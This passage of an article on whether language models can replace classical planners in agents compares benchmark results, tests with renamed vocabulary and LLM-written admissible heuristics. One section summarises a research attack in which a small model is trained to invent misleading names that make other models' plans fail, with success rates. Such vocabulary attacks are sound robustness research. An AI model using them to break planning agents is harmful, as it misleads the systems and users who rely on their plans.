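| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
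| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so the general claim that language models can't plan no longer holds. Gemini's lead over the best planner is less certain, because it is only 11 tasks and a second run might reverse it. Corrêa and colleagues don't cover newer models, the best of which would probably solve more than 245 tasks.

Results differ greatly between domains, which the totals don't show. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate, collecting spanners that can each tighten only one nut. The obvious solution is to pick up every spanner on the way, and a model can apply this to a path of any length. A planner whose heuristic ignores deleted facts can fail to account for spanners being used up. That may be why Scorpion Maidu solved only 30 of these tasks. In Rovers, up to 29 vehicles divide up sampling, photography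 and radio contact. No equally simple strategy works there, and the planner solved almost twice as many tasks as Gemini.

The two work well together because they are good at different things. Adding up the better result in each domain gives 279 solved tasks, so an agent that ran both on every task would solve at least that many.

Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for the other 115 tasks, about a third of the total. Scorpion Maidu failed on slightly more, but a planner that runs out of time returns no plan. A language model may return one that looks complete but doesn't work, and an agent would start carrying it out unless VAL rejected it first.

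### What happens when the names change

Renaming the actions, facts and objects throughout a task tests how much a model relies on what words mean. The preconditions and effects stay the same, but "take extinguisher" might become a string of random letters. The renamed task has the same plans apart from the names, and a planner solves it in the same way.

When names were replaced with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of the 360 tasks, close to Scorpion Maidu's 234. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and GPT-4.1 solved none. In its reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure, so what it had learned about them in training may still have helped. It never recognised the other four, yet lost only seven tasks across them. Recalling known puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

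Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced Blocksworld's vocabulary with new names in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% when every name was new. The model wrote more malformed and infeasible actions but never refused a task.

Carefully chosen misleading names cause more planning failures than random ones. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent such names, rewarding it when another model's plan failed. They used a symbolic solver to confirm that each renamed task could still be solved. One very simple task was to pick up a key and open a locked door. The table gives the success rates for two reasoning models from 2025.

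| Method | DeepSeek-R1: original names | Random words | Attack | o4-mini: original names | Random words | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the whole plan | 83% | 73% | 14% | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Up to three rounds with a checker | 85% | 75% | 27% | 100% | 85% | 32% |
| ReAct | 99% | 92% | 53% | 99% | 85% | 40% |
| Model writes a formal problem and code to solve it | 98% | 93% | 3% | 80% | 73% | 18% |

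Feedback from a checker helped only a little. The last row matters most for agents with planners, because it shows that a solver can't make up for a language model's mistakes in writing the problem. In the firefighter agent, people wrote the domain definition and ordinary code supplies the facts, so strange names in either would not affect the search. They could still affect the choice of goal if they appeared in the phrases given to the language model.

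The attack exposes a weakness, but few agents will encounter names this misleading, since developers normally choose sensible ones. Some real systems do use opaque codes for their parts and procedures, and translating those codes before planning may help. When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out the ordinary meaning of each misleading name, it recovered most of them, and it planned well once the task used its translations. The model could evidently interpret the names and could plan, but had trouble doing both at once.

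### Does it help to try actions in a simulator?

A model can test its actions one by one in a simulator before the real agent acts, instead of writing a whole plan. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, March 2026) compared the two methods on 102 Blocksworld tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, with a limit of three minutes per task.

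In the direct method, the model wrote a complete plan, and a validator checked it. If the plan failed, the model started again without any information about why. In the step-by-step method, the model could request a list of the applicable actions, take one, view the new state, and return to the start if it got stuck.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
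| Step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | none |

Three more solutions are a small gain for almost six times as many tokens per solved task, and with a single run per task the gain could be chance. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave the wrong kind of feedback, because it confirmed that an action was possible but not that it brought the goal closer. A planner's heuristic estimates that progress, and they propose adding one to the simulator's replies.

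The step-by-step agent also gave up on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable, but the direct method solved four of them. However, the two language-model methods together solved five of the 15 tasks on which Fast Downward ran out of time. For one of those five, only the step-by-step agent found a plan, which had 186 steps.

### Choosing, finding and checking

An agent has to choose a goal, find a plan for it and check the plan. A stronger model affects each of these jobs differently.

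Planners don't choose goals. A stronger model may well choose better ones, but the experiments above didn't test this because every task came with its goal. VAL can't check the choice either, since it tests a plan only against the goal it is given.

The strongest models can now often find a plan themselves. If VAL accepts a model's plan, that plan is as trustworthy as one from Fast Downward, since both are valid for the same domain file. But if no plan exists, a complete planner can prove it by ruling out every possibility, and the agent can then drop the goal. Fifteen rejected plans from a language model don't prove that the goal is unreachable, because the sixteenth might work.

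Language models have had particular difficulty recognising unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a partial explanation. They asked open models with up to 27 billion parameters eight kinds of question about planning tasks. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is applicable, which state it leads to and whether a plan is valid, but barely improved answers about which facts can ever become true or which must become true on the way to the goal.

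The results fitted best with a statistical model in which a correct answer requires two separate abilities:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the levels of those abilities that a question requires, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.3 answers correctly only about 29% of the time. The study didn't include the strongest models, which may have overcome this weakness.

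Checking plans is the job where it makes the least sense to replace a conventional program with a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to puzzles similar to map colouring. The criticism made its results worse, because it passed over correct solutions and ended with wrong ones. Newer models check plans better, but even a perfect one would be no more accurate than the conventional program, which runs almost instantly.

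### What a developer saves without the planner

VAL requires the same domain file, objects, initial state and goal as a planner. Gemini also received those files in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. A developer who replaced Fast Downward in the firefighter agent with a strong model would no longer need the planner's search, but would still have to define what lifting Peter out of the car requires and changes. Any mistake in that definition would affect VAL's checks just as it affects a planner's plans.

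Keeping the planner takes little extra effort, because the laborious part is writing the domain model. Corrêa and colleagues note that planners solve some of the tasks within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the 360 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory to run.

For a game character, the delay matters more than the hardware. If the rate of 47 reasoning tokens per step held for the car fire, the four-step plan would take about 190 tokens, or about two seconds at an assumed 100 tokens per second. Fast Downward returns a plan almost instantly. A thousand-step plan would take about 47,000 tokens, or nearly eight minutes, and would come close to the 65,536-token reasoning limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached on the tasks with random names.

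If nobody has a domain model, neither a planner nor VAL can be used, and a language model that can plan from an English description saves the most work. The agent may still be able to test the plan in a simulator, which LLM-Modulo allows as a critic. A training framework such as Rhymas could in principle run a proposed plan in a copy of the scene before the character begins.

A strong model is also a useful backup when the planner times out. The agent could give the planner a few seconds, then ask the model for a plan and have VAL check it. Alternatively, it could predict which of the two will succeed. Debnath and colleagues found that a decades-old planning heuristic ranks tasks by the length of their shortest plan with an average correlation of 0.93, much better than a neural network they built for the purpose. But plan length doesn't fully determine whether a language model can solve a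 task, because the names used in the task also matter. To route tasks well, a developer therefore has to measure where the particular model fails, which isn't necessary if the agent always tries the planner first.

### Shortest plans

Some agents need the shortest plan, for example because every action costs money. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success. Bohnet and colleagues also tested plan length, using Blocksworld tasks where a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Suppose the goal is to put one block on another, with seven blocks on top of the first and three on top of the second. Moving each of these ten blocks to the table takes two actions, and moving the first block onto the second takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

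Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than a hundred blocks to stack, while the planner LAMA reached its limit at about 25. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks, but it had only 60 seconds for each. The paper describes Gemini's plans as close to perfect, but it reports that for the tasks with many blocks to stack, about 58% of the plans were valid and 21% were the shortest possible, so almost two thirds of the valid plans were longer than necessary. In a harder variant, where two of the blocks to be stacked started in each tower, only 10% of the plans were the shortest possible.

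VAL can confirm that a plan works, but not that it is the shortest. Proving that would require ruling out every shorter plan, which again takes a search.

### Using a strong model to improve the planner

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, use a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with that search. The model never writes a plan. It writes a heuristic for a whole domain, together with a proof that the heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal. Researchers call such a heuristic admissible, and with one, A* search always returns a shortest plan if it finds any. The proof rests on two properties:

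h(s) = 0 for every goal state s

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a leads from s to s′

h(s) is the estimate for state s, and c(a) is the cost of action a. The second property means that an action can lower the estimate by no more than its own cost. The estimate has to fall to zero along any plan, so it can't start above the plan's total cost.

For lifts, GPT-5.6 Sol's heuristic estimates the remaining steps by adding two for every waiting passenger (one to get in and one to get out), one for every passenger already inside, and one for every other floor the lift still has to visit. If two people on floor 1 want to go to floor 5 and the lift is on floor 3, the estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, which is also the length of the shortest plan.

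The proof checker Lean verifies each proof, so nobody has to trust the model's judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic with an accepted proof for all 13 domains tested. LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner for this purpose. On 270 tasks from three unpublished domains, which the model can't have seen in training, LeanPlan found shortest plans for 67 and Scorpion for 51.

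Once the heuristic is ready, LeanPlan solves new tasks in the domain without calling a language model. That suits a simulation with a fixed set of actions, because the expensive model is used only once, before any exercise begins. The heuristic for Spanner also counts the remaining spanners and rules out any state with too few for the remaining nuts. A similar heuristic for firefighting would immediately rule out a state with only nine extinguishers for ten fires.

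The proofs hold only for tasks that meet certain assumptions, for example that each block has at most one block directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches, which exposed a mistake in one of the competition's training tasks, where a robot stood on a tile that the file also listed as clear. A developer could add similar checks to the burning-car scene, such as that every extinguisher is in exactly one place.
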